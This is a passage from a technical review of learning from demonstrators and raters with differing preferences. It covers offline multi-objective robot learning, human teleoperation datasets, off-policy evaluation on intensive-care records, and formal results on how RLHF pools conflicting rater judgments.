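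On one hopping task, relabelling half the steps did not hurt performance, relabelling three quarters lowered it by about half a standard deviation, and relabelling all of them lowered it by 3.5 standard deviations. *Hindsight Preference Replay* may report better results because it keeps the original experience alongside the relabelled copies, which make up between 30 and 70 per cent of each training batch. Hypervolume rose in five of six tasks, with the largest gain on a simulated humanoid, from 0.52 to 9.63 million, but fell from 8.72 to 5.99 million on HalfCheetah. The method also adds copies with preferences close to the requested one, so relabelling by outcome may not account for all of the improvement.

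Only part of this applies to offline learning. An online agent that learns a narrow range of behaviour then collects narrow data, but a fixed log can't become narrower. D4MORL's demonstrators also had varied preferences, so the estimates of those preferences remain spread out, which probably protects the strictest filter there. A log from demonstrators with similar preferences would lack this protection. The repair doesn't apply directly either, because an unlabelled log contains no requested preference to blend in.

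The closest offline equivalent is a looser filter that pairs each recording with a range of preferences around its estimate. Lin and colleagues used only the two extremes, pairing each recording with either its own estimate or any preference at all. Random preferences did no detectable harm in the online study, but those agents had no cloning term. With a cloning term, random pairing made squared-error policies perform very poorly on unfiltered data. Giving the critic a wide range of preferences and the cloning term a narrow one might therefore help, although neither study tested this.

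### Learning from demonstrators who shared one preference

Lin and colleagues switched off their filter for MOSB, the nine single-preference datasets described earlier. In such data, returns differ mostly because of skill, chance and the stage of training, so the formula would estimate preferences that no demonstrator had.

Even so, the diffusion learner beat the recorded returns on all nine. On the "medium" HalfCheetah data, which came from a partly trained policy, its hypervolume was 35.6 million, against 13.2 million for the recorded returns. Demonstrations made for one preference can therefore help train a policy for other preferences.

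However, much of the gain may come from improving on a mediocre demonstrator, which would benefit users whatever their preference. On the medium data, hypervolume nearly tripled. When the HalfCheetah data also included recordings by an expert, it rose by only 26 per cent, from 2.70 for the recorded returns to 3.39 for the diffusion learner. The learner's regularisation weight was also tuned in live trials, so the method did not rely on the log alone.

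Methods that need preference labels did much worse when Lin and colleagues gave them estimated ones. On the medium HalfCheetah data, labelled cloning and MORvS(P) both reached 1.17, less than the recorded returns. Inaccurate labels, the cause Lin and colleagues give, can't be the whole explanation, because conservative Q-learning needs no labels and reached only 1.19. Both labelled methods also imitate without a critic, which limits how far they can improve on a mediocre demonstrator.

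### Inferring the user's preference from demonstrations

Users may find it easier to show what they want than to state weights. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) infers a person's weights from a demonstration by searching for those that best explain the recorded actions. It assumes that the person's preference is linear and doesn't change over time.

In their later paper, Lin and colleagues apply a similar idea to offline learning with a method called PDOA (Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation). They first train a preference-conditioned policy and critic on labelled recordings. A new user then supplies a few demonstrations, and the method looks for the preference ω that gives them the highest average score:

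log π(a | s, ω) − δ·‖Q(s, a, ω) − (r + γV(s′, ω))‖².

The first term is high if the policy for ω would probably have taken the demonstrated action a. The second penalises any difference between the critic's prediction for ω and the immediate reward r plus the estimated value V of the next state s′. The constant δ sets the strength of this penalty. The score also includes a bonus for preferences that were common in the training data. This bonus matters less as the number of demonstrated steps grows, so with few steps, the estimate for a user with a rare preference may be too close to the majority's preference.

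The experiments on D4MORL used 128 demonstrated steps from two expert trajectories. The inferred preferences closely followed the true ones, especially with the diffusion learner, and the resulting policies performed about as well as those given the true preference. Even 16 steps were enough to produce a wide range of policies. When Lin and colleagues instead cloned the whole mixture and fine-tuned the clone on the same 128 steps, the fine-tuned policies stayed close to the original clone for every user. A few good demonstrations may not be enough to undo the averaging in a policy that has been trained on many preferences.

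Because PDOA uses actions, it can avoid the units problem. In the example with the curve x²/4 + y² = 1, suppose the training labels came from returns, so every balanced driver is labelled (0.8, 0.2). A balanced user's demonstration would then match the policy for (0.8, 0.2), which learned from balanced drivers and so does what this user wants. The wrong label does no harm because training and inference both use it. This works fully only for pure imitation, since a critic would use (0.8, 0.2) as the real weights and push the policy towards speed.

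Lin and colleagues also apply the method to tasks where the demonstrations respect an unstated safety limit. They treat each cost as another objective by subtracting it from the highest cost in the dataset, then estimate the training labels from returns. To be cautious, they raise the inferred weight on safety by about half its estimated standard deviation. With the diffusion learner, this led to few violations of the limit.

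In all these tests, the demonstrators were competent and their behaviour resembled something in the training data. A clumsy user would get a policy for whichever preference best explains their mistakes. A user with an unfamiliar aim would also get an estimate, even if no preference explained their actions well.

### Training one planner per objective

In *TORA*, Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) avoid estimating the demonstrators' preferences. They argue that people rarely know their preferences clearly enough to attach exact weights to their past actions. Their method trains a separate planner for each objective and combines the planners only when a user arrives.

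Training starts with a reference model, a diffusion planner that learns to generate sequences of states like those in the whole dataset. Li and colleagues then draw pairs of recorded segments and note which of the two did better on each objective. For each objective, they fine-tune a copy of the reference model to favour the better segments. They use direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models that learns from such comparisons. To make a plan for a user with preference ω, they combine the planners' noise predictions at every denoising step:

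ε(x) = ω₁ε₁(x) + ω₂ε₂(x) + …

As in *MODULI*, a separate network then turns the planned states into actions.

The table compares hypervolume on expert D4MORL data, in the same units as before.

| Robot | Filtered diffusion, estimated preferences (Lin and colleagues) | TORA, no preferences in training | Behaviour policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.15 | 6.21 | 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.75 | 5.71 | 5.79 |
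| Swimmer | 3.19 | 3.17 | 3.25 |
| Walker2d | 5.02 | 5.16 | 5.21 |

TORA comes within 3 per cent of the behaviour policies on all four robots. The comparison with filtered diffusion is approximate because Li and colleagues tested 501 preferences instead of 101. Their table also leaves out Hopper, on which several other methods did badly.

The composition rule follows from the KL solution given earlier. Let p_ref(τ) be the reference model's probability of a trajectory τ, and let κ be the regularisation weight. The ideal planner for objective i is pᵢ(τ) ∝ p_ref(τ)·exp(Rᵢ(τ)/κ). Raising each pᵢ to the power ωᵢ and multiplying them gives

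p₁^ω₁ · p₂^ω₂ · … ∝ p_ref(τ)·exp(ω·R(τ)/κ),

because the weights sum to one. The right-hand side is the ideal planner for a user with preference ω.

The reference model therefore has the same influence whatever the user's preference. It reflects how many demonstrators of each kind were in the data, although Li and colleagues describe it as free of preference bias. If only one driver in five at the junction is thrifty and κ is 4, the ideal planner for fuel starts gently with a probability of only 0.40, as calculated earlier. TORA removes the need for labels, but a user with a minority preference can still get the majority's behaviour. D4MORL's wide spread of preferences makes this hard to detect.

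The rule is also exact only for finished plans, but the planner applies it to partly noisy ones. Suppose two planners produce bell curves with the same centre and variances of 1 and 1/9. Combining them equally gives a variance of 0.2, and adding noise of variance 1 then raises this to 1.2. Adding the noise before combining them gives 1.43.

Fine-tuning can cause a worse error if it makes the planners too narrow. Suppose the planner for time always passes an obstacle on the left, at −1, the planner for fuel always passes it on the right, at +1, and both produce bell curves of the same width. Combining them equally gives a bell curve centred on 0, where the obstacle is. The ideal planners would avoid this because each would keep some probability on both routes.

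It is also unclear what the user's weights mean in TORA. The comparisons record only which segment is better, so a slightly faster segment and a far faster one count the same. The training labels therefore don't depend on the choice of units, but the scale of the scores the planners learn from them depends partly on how long fine-tuning lasts. Equal weights balance these learned scores and may not balance the measured returns equally. Hypervolume does not measure this discrepancy, and Li and colleagues do not report expected utility. For tasks with a safety limit, they tried a range of weights and kept the safe combination with the highest reward. A user who states weights without such trials could get a different trade-off from the one they intended.

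## Evidence from human demonstrators and clinical records

Programs supplied the demonstrations in the experiments described so far, and the researchers usually knew each program's objective. People also act differently from one another, but often for reasons unrelated to their preferences.

### Goals, style and skill

Two drivers may behave differently at the same junction because they want different things, as the hurried and thrifty drivers do. One may be less skilled, like the clumsy driver whose return of (2, 6) was worse for everybody than (3, 8). Or they may differ only in style, so that both achieve (3, 8) but change lanes at different points.

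Squared-error cloning averages the drivers' actions in all three cases. The policy could instead adopt either driver's way, which harms no user if the drivers differ only in style, but if their goals differ, the other driver gets a car that pursues the wrong goal.

A style becomes a preference once a user cares about it. In *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026), pushing a door is the task, pushing it slowly or forcefully is the style, and the user chooses the style. Li and colleagues likewise count setting a mug on a coaster as a preference because a user cares about it.

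Other differences between demonstrations do not reflect preferences. *TRIP-Bag* (2026) describes people operating a pair of robot arms by remote control. In one task, each person brought the arms together in a different area, even with identical equipment in the same room. The area where one person did this also varied from room to room, largely because the height and placement of the equipment changed their posture.

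### One operator against six

The standard human dataset for this question is robomimic, from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). People controlled simulated robot arms remotely. For each task, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations, and six operators of varying skill gave 50 each. The operators all had the same goal but differed in skill and, to some extent, in style.

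The table gives success rates in per cent for moving a can to a bin, fitting a square nut on a rod, and passing a hammer between two arms.

| Method | Can, one operator | Can, six | Nut, one operator | Nut, six | Hammer, one operator | Hammer, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 95.3 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 52.7 | 17.3 | 11.3 |
| Cloning with memory of recent states | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 65.3 |
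| Hierarchical cloning | 100.0 | 91.3 | 82.6 | 60.7 | 48.6 | 14.0 |
| IRIS (hierarchical, with value estimates) | 100.0 | 92.7 | 78.7 | 52.7 | 41.3 | 10.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 88.7 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 38.0 | 22.0 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No method did better with six operators, although they supplied 50 per cent more demonstrations. Differences in operator skill explain much of this. On the nut task, plain cloning succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time with 100 demonstrations from the two best operators and 22.0 per cent with 100 from the two worst. When Mandlekar and colleagues combined these two sets, the success rate of plain cloning fell to 46.7 per cent, but that of cloning with memory rose from 66.0 per cent with the best operators' data alone to 73.3 per cent.

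Memory may help because the policy can use recent steps in place of a missing label. This is useful here, since the policy only needs to do the task in one consistent way.

Policies trained on these data do seem to average several plausible actions. The network with memory normally predicts a mixture of several bell curves. When Mandlekar and colleagues made it predict a single action instead, its success on the six-operator data fell considerably, by 58 per cent of its original value on the hammer task.

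Value learning generally did worse than cloning on human demonstrations. Batch-constrained Q-learning beat cloning on program-generated data for the can task (75.3 to 64.7 per cent) but lost to it on every human dataset for the three tasks in the table. In a further test, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. Although the data marked which attempts had succeeded, plain cloning did best, succeeding 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.7 for batch-constrained Q-learning and 6.0 for conservative Q-learning. The evidence that a critic can sort useful demonstrations from harmful ones therefore comes mainly from simulated demonstrators.

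### Demonstrations that do not fit together

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, start with one operator's demonstrations and measure how well a newcomer's fit with them. They train five networks on the first operator's data. If the five disagree about a state by more than a threshold, the state is unfamiliar and any new action counts as compatible. If they agree, the compatibility of a new action a is

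M = 1 − min( (π(s) − a)² / λ, 1 ),

where π(s) is the action that the networks predict and λ sets the tolerance. For the square nut, λ is 0.4, so an action with a squared difference of 0.1 scores 0.75 and one with 0.4 or more scores zero.

They then added one operator's data at a time and retrained the policy after each addition, with and without the actions that scored badly. The table gives success rates in per cent. The same operator number may refer to different people on different tasks.

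| Data added | Square nut, all | Square nut, filtered | Round nut, all | Round nut, filtered | Hammer in drawer, all | Hammer in drawer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | – | 13.3 | – | 24.7 | – |
| Operator 1 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| Operator 2 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| Operator 3 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Operator 4 | 27.3 | 37.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

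Adding a few demonstrations from another operator can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. On the drawer task, adding five demonstrations from operator 4 to 25 from the first operator cut success from 24.7 to 4.0 per cent. Even after filtering, data from operators 3 and 4 left success on this task far below 24.7 per cent, which contradicts Gandhi and colleagues' claim that adding filtered data left the policy at least as good as before.

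Skill is again a possible explanation. The four square-nut operators come from robomimic, where the first two belonged to the "better" group and the other two to the "okay" group. This grouping matches the order of the results. The problem also persisted with a network that can represent two separate ways of acting. Its success rate on the square nut fell from 23.3 to 10.0 per cent when operator 4's data was added.

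An experiment with a real robot arm gives better evidence about style. The robot had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The first operator always tilted the pan forward, and a policy trained on 15 of these demonstrations succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Four newcomers then each gave five demonstrations in their own way, sometimes tilting the pan sideways. Adding one newcomer's data lowered success to 30 per cent on average. In one failed attempt, the robot moved sideways and forward, apparently mixing the two techniques. Slow or hesitant movement probably did not cause the drop in success, because the newcomers' demonstrations were shorter than the first operator's, at 264 steps against 307.

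When Gandhi and colleagues showed the same newcomers examples of the first operator's technique and pointed out where their own differed, the resulting policies succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Everyone gave the unguided demonstrations first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A simulated test with the round nut avoided this problem by randomly assigning 16 people to guidance or no guidance. The effect was smaller, with success rates of 15.7 per cent after guidance and 9.6 per cent without it.

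None of this would handle different goals well. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of whether to pour the milk or the cereal first. If the first operator starts with the cereal, the interface will steer every later user towards doing the same, whatever they prefer, so the robot may become more reliable at following the first operator's preference instead of the user's.

### Speed, strategy and pooled teachers

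The gap in success between policies trained on one operator and on several persists when the number of demonstrations is the same. Yang, Qian and colleagues (*Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization*, 2026) trained policies for a real robot arm on either 150 recordings from one operator or 50 from each of three. The success rate was 48.6 per cent with one operator and 22.2 per cent with three.

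Their remedy selects points from each recording so that consecutive points are separated by a similar amount of movement and acceleration. This removes idle pauses but keeps the careful slowing down before a grasp. It raised success to 72.2 per cent with one operator and 45.8 per cent with three. Irregular speed was evidently a problem within each person's recordings, but removing it didn't reduce the loss from combining three people's recordings, which stayed at 26.4 points. The experiment doesn't show whether style or skill caused that loss, because the single operator may have been unusually good.

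Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, also target speed. They argue that a robot benefits from seeing different paths to the same result, but that variation in speed along a path is mostly noise. They train a network to predict the typical speed for each camera view, then stretch or compress the recorded movements to match. The average score on four tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53. With only 15 demonstrations of making a sandwich, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.52.

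These gains don't show how much of the difficulty came from differences between people, since there was no single-operator comparison. The method is also unsuitable where speed matters to the user, as it does to this report's drivers. The hurried and thrifty drivers prefer different speeds, and the method would replace both with something close to their average before training begins. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsuitable for tasks such as table tennis, where speed affects the outcome.

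Another approach uses the robot's own attempts to identify which demonstrations it can copy. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) start with demonstrations that all succeed but use strategies of differing reliability. For example, a person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a robot copying that grip may drop it. The researchers train a policy on all the demonstrations, let it practise, and train a classifier to tell its successes from its failures. Discarding the demonstrations that resembled failures raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points.

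The demonstrators here use different strategies, but they all want the spoon in the rack. If their preferences conflicted, the same filter could remove a minority's demonstrations just because they are rare. Chen and colleagues note that a robot may fail at a strategy because the data contain too few examples of it. If few drivers are thrifty, the car may be bad at driving the way they do, and the filter would then make the shortage worse by removing some of their demonstrations.

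In Sagheb and Losey's *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), the demonstrators differed mainly in skill. The experiments pooled demonstrations from 20 people who were all trying to teach the same tasks, including air hockey with a real robot arm. The method assumes that each person may have meant a slightly different action from the one they gave. It accepts any action within a set distance of the demonstrated one and looks for a simple policy that fits the whole dataset. On robomimic's can task, its success rate was 21 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of plain behavior cloning. Sagheb and Losey warn that the method would probably collapse to one task if the demonstrators had different goals, which they consider a more severe problem than differences of style.

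This emphasis on skill is common. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that much imitation research assumes a single near-optimal expert. The paper compares methods for learning from several demonstrators, who vary in expertise.

In studies where users' goals do differ, the researchers have usually chosen those goals. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), the users who correct a shared robot are all scripts. One wants it to pass through a low gap, another through a high gap, and a third through the high gap at a slow speed. Robledo and colleagues recorded a robot wiping a table at five heights and folding a shirt at three degrees of tightness, but they chose those settings themselves.

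The experiments with human demonstrators show that mixing people's data can seriously harm the learned policy, and they support averaging as one of the causes. They did not measure how much worse the policy serves a user when the other demonstrators have different goals. I expect the harm to be at least as large as from differences in style when the actions differ as much, because a policy that settles on one way of acting avoids averaging but may still pursue someone else's goal.

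### Intensive-care records

Doctors in intensive care face conflicting objectives, and hospitals record what the doctors do. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, trained policies on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of patient records. They scored survival and length of stay, counting shorter stays as better.

Three of their methods take a preference as input. One is a version of the PEDA transformer of Zhu and colleagues, and the other two are forms of conservative Pareto Q-learning (CPQL), a value-based method. "Conditioned" CPQL attaches the preference to its input, while "adaptive" CPQL uses it to adjust how the network processes the patient's state. The three single-objective methods are cloning, conservative Q-learning and a double deep Q-network, a standard value learner. Those that need a reward use one that weights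 survival and length of stay equally.

Nobody tried the policies on patients, so Bansal and Sharma used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would perform from data that other policies produced. Their first estimator, weighted importance sampling (WIS), gives each recorded patient the weight

ρ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

where π is the new policy, π_b is the estimated policy of the clinicians, and the product runs over all the patient's treatment decisions. The estimate is the average recorded return under these weights. Patients who happened to receive the treatment that the new policy recommends therefore count for more.

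Few patients may have a nonzero weight. Suppose the new policy recommends a single treatment at each decision, and clinicians chose that treatment half the time. After ten decisions, only about one patient in 1,024 would have received the recommended treatment every time, and all the others would have a weight of zero.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids these products. It trains a critic for the new policy on the recorded data and averages the critic's estimates over the patients' initial states. But the critic has to estimate the value of treatments that clinicians rarely gave, so it can make the same extrapolation errors as any other offline critic.

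Bansal and Sharma report both estimates for 11 preferences, ranging from all weight on length of stay to all weight on survival. The scores below are averages over these preferences.

| Method | Takes a preference | WIS | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA transformer | yes | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Adaptive CPQL | yes | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Conditioned CPQL | yes | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Conservative Q-learning | no | 0.88 | 0.55 |
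| Double deep Q-network | no | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Cloning | no | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The two estimators rank the methods very differently. Cloning comes last under WIS and third under FQE, while conservative Q-learning comes first under WIS and fourth under FQE.

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the PEDA transformer adapts well to changing priorities and should encourage the use of multi-objective methods. Their results support this only weakly. Under WIS, the transformer beats conservative Q-learning by at most 0.03 at any preference and trails it by as much as 0.32. Under FQE, it scores best at seven of the 11 preferences. But when only survival matters, it scores 0.529, the same as cloning and less than the 0.574 of the double deep Q-network, which cannot respond to the preference.

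The WIS scores are also very uncertain. When all the weight is on survival, the transformer's score is 0.913, with a confidence interval 0.621 wide. FQE's intervals are at most 0.003 wide, but a narrow interval is little evidence that the critic is right.

A policy that imitates the clinicians should do about as well as they did, so cloning can be used to check both estimators. For survival alone, WIS scores cloning at 0.045 and FQE scores it at 0.529. Unless the two scores use different scales, at least one is badly wrong. Comparing them with the patients' actual average outcome would help show which, but the benchmark doesn't include that figure.

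Another odd result is that conservative Q-learning has a WIS score of 0.883 at every preference. For a fixed policy, that means its returns on survival and length of stay are exactly equal, which would be unlikely by chance. It could happen if a few patients had nearly all the weight.

### Why the records hide the damage

Even with perfect estimators, the benchmark would not measure the effect of conflicting demonstrations. Measuring that effect would require comparing a policy trained on all the clinicians' decisions with one trained only on decisions made under a similar preference, but the records do not contain the clinicians' preferences.

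Estimating a doctor's preferences from patient outcomes would give absurd results. If a patient dies on the second day, the stay is short and the survival score is zero. Dividing each component of the return by their sum, as Lin and colleagues do for robots, would then suggest that the doctor cared only about keeping the stay short.

Treatment records are weak evidence of a doctor's preferences, because patients differ. Suppose one doctor keeps patients in intensive care two days longer than another. The first may put more weight on survival, or may receive sicker patients. Adjusting for recorded vital signs and laboratory results helps, but a doctor also responds to things the record may omit, such as how a patient looks or what the family has said. Training a policy on such data can therefore confuse differences between patients with differences between doctors.

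A trial could settle some of this, but it would be hard to justify giving patients a policy to find out how much harm mixed demonstrations do. Off-policy evaluation is the obvious substitute, but it can miss this harm when it treats all clinicians as one policy. Suppose half the doctors always use drug A and half always use drug B. Either drug works well, but switching between them is dangerous. If the recorded state omits earlier drugs, a cloned policy chooses between A and B independently at each decision and keeps switching. The estimated clinician policy π_b has the same probabilities as the cloned policy, so every ratio in the WIS formula is 1. The estimate is then the average outcome of patients who each received a single drug, so the dangerous policy appears as good as the doctors.

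## Formal results on pooling the judgments of people who disagree

Doctors and robot operators show what they would do. People who help to train language models more often compare: a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number r, so that

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Two answers with equal rewards are each chosen half the time, and an answer whose reward is 2 higher than the other's has an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. Fitting finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, and further training then moves the language model towards answers with high rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model usually receives the prompt and the answer, but nothing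 about the rater.

### How pooled comparisons rank the options

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that rewards fitted to preference data with hidden context rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can represent any function.

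Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank answer A above B and B above C, while 40 per cent rank B above C and C above A. The usual Borda scoring gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. A averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and C averages 0.4. B wins, although 60 per cent of raters rank A first. The fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the model predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. Separate policies would give A to the majority and B to the minority.

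B wins only because the comparisons include C. If raters compared only A with B, A would win. If each answer in a pair is drawn independently, A gets the higher reward as long as C makes up less than a fifth of the answers drawn. Whoever selects the comparisons can therefore change which answer the model learns to give.

B may still be the better single answer. If each rater values their three answers at 1, 0.5 and 0, A has an average utility of 0.6 and B has 0.7. But if the majority values B at only 0.1, B's average falls to 0.46 and A is better. Raters would make the same choices in both cases, so we can't tell from the comparisons which case we are in. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons with hidden context may not be enough to determine which answer has the higher average utility. They also show that the fitted ranking does match the ranking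 by average utility if disagreement acts like the same random noise on every answer.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled reward therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time, but a few may lose their chance of affording college. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

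Pooling also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the majority in the example falsely ranks C above B, the scores become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so the majority's favourite, A, wins.

Some hidden context can be detected without labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answer explained 89 per cent of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent on the two combined. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 25 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harm. In another version of the method, scoring each answer near the bottom of its range cut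 this to 13 per cent. This caution works well when one of the objectives is safety, but it would also count against an answer that a minority loves and others dislike.

### Two places where preferences mix

Language-model training usually maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty from the junction example. Here the penalty measures the policy's distance from a reference model, a copy of the language model from before this stage of training, so the best policy reweights the reference probabilities by exp(r/κ). The reference model serves as the mixed behaviour policy because it learned from text by many people.

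A user can therefore often get answers they like less, even if the reward model represents their preferences exactly. Suppose the reference model gives the style of answer this user likes 10 per cent of the time and a more popular style 90 per cent of the time, and the user's reward is 2 higher for the first. The trained model then gives the preferred style only 45 per cent of the time at κ = 1, but 86 per cent of the time at κ = 0.5.

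With a pooled reward, lowering κ no longer brings the policy closer to what the user wants. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that as the KL limit loosens, RLHF moves all the probability to the Borda winner. The simulated robots had measured objectives, and only the weights varied between users. A comparison records only which option was preferred, and raters may have different objectives or, like the commuter fined for every late arrival, may not combine them linearly. Pooling can then distort both the estimate of value and the behaviour that the policy stays close to.

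### The loss to a minority, and the max-min remedy

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to put a minimum on what a group loses when everybody shares one reward model. Their bound has the form

loss ≥ c·ε(1 − q)/κ²,

where q is the group's share of the raters, c collects constants that depend on the model, and ε measures how unusual the group's preferences are. The loss is relative to the policy that would suit the group best. So the bound is higher for small groups and for groups with distinctive tastes.

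This "impossibility result" is weaker than its name suggests. ε is the minority's distance from a chosen comparison group minus the distance of the next most distant group. If three groups all disagree equally, ε is zero and the bound is uninformative, although pooling clearly hurts them. The bound also looks too strong for groups that differ only slightly. Under the KL-penalised objective, a group that receives policy π instead of its own best policy π_u loses exactly κ·KL(π‖π_u), which for small disagreements grows with the square of the difference in rewards. The proof outline also squares that difference, but the final formula is proportional to ε.

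As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues first sort raters into groups by assigning each rater to whichever of several reward models best explains their choices, refitting each model to its own raters, and repeating. They then train one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off, minus the KL penalty. The table applies the max-min idea to answers A and B, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and no KL penalty.

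| Policy | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always B (Borda winner) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| B two thirds of the time, A otherwise (max-min) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Each group's favourite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Max-min divides the loss more evenly, but a shared policy can't remove it.

The experiments used artificial raters. In the larger one, GPT-4 imitated two groups of users with opposite tastes. A single reward model trained on both groups' choices predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time when the groups were equal in size, 49 per cent (no better than chance) when the first group was twice as large, and 42 per cent when it was ten times as large. The model's accuracy for the first group stayed between 67 and 73 per cent.

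After policy training with a ten-to-one ratio between the groups, the second group preferred the trained model to the untrained one only 45 or 46 per cent of the time in each of the three datasets. With the max-min policy, the figure was between 56 and 60 per cent. But that policy apparently learned from groups of equal size, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward trained on equal groups. The max-min policy's figures for the second group were 8, 2 and 3 percentage points higher than that baseline's, measured on 50 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge.

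Max-min training also depends on the additive constant in each group's rewards, which comparisons can't determine. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it would make the group look so well off that max-min training would ignore it.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues ask whether the trained model achieves a high average utility, which is a more modest question than whether a minority gets what it wants. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any single policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers a to b with probability σ(g·(u(a) − u(b))), where g measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At g = 5, a person whose utilities for two answers differ by 0.2 chooses the one they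 value more 73 per cent of the time.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(g/2)·(1 + e⁻ᵍ)/(1 − e⁻ᵍ),

which is 1.08 at g = 1 and 2.53 at g = 5. The proof hides a valuable answer among many ordinary ones. Take g = 5, and suppose that about 2.5 per cent of people value answer X at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones then cancel, and every pair of answers splits the raters equally. The data look like coin tosses, so no method can find X, although its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other answer.

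Recording several choices per person could help, because people who favour X would do so consistently. But RLHF discards that pattern, and Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to RLHF.

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 at g = 5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in g, because the comparisons may involve answers that the reference model rarely gives. For example, suppose that g = 5 and that 97 per cent of people value answers X, Y and Z at 0.2, 0 and 1, while 3 per cent value Y at 1 and the others at 0. X beats Z 3.2 per cent of the time and Y beats Z 3.6 per cent of the time. If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the fitted reward ranks Y above X, although X would win 71 per cent of direct comparisons with Y. This does no harm if the policy can choose Z. But if the reference model almost never produces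 Z, the KL limit leaves a choice between X and Y, and RLHF picks Y, whose average utility is 0.03, against 0.19 for X. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model itself.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible distortion, with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half the time against those of any other permitted policy, without fitting a reward. The distortion guarantee is about the worst case, so Nash learning can still do worse than RLHF in a particular case. In the 60–40 example, it chooses A, which beats both other answers but, with evenly spaced utilities, has a lower average utility than the Borda winner.

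Distortion compares a method with the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model, so it leaves out whatever a user loses because the reference model fits other people's tastes better. That best policy is also shared by everyone, so distortion leaves out what users lose by not having a policy suited to them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Every shared policy has an average utility of ½, while a policy given the user's type achieves 1.

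The GLHF method learns one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input. The groups may overlap, and each user supplies a single comparison. It aims to ensure that, within every group, no fixed mixture of answers would beat the policy on average. The error in this guarantee shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so achieving the same error for a group with 1 per cent of the users takes about a hundred times as many comparisons overall as achieving it for the whole population.

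The benefit depends on how well group membership predicts what people like. If it has no predictive value, the worst-case bound is the same as for a shared policy. If a group's members have the same favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

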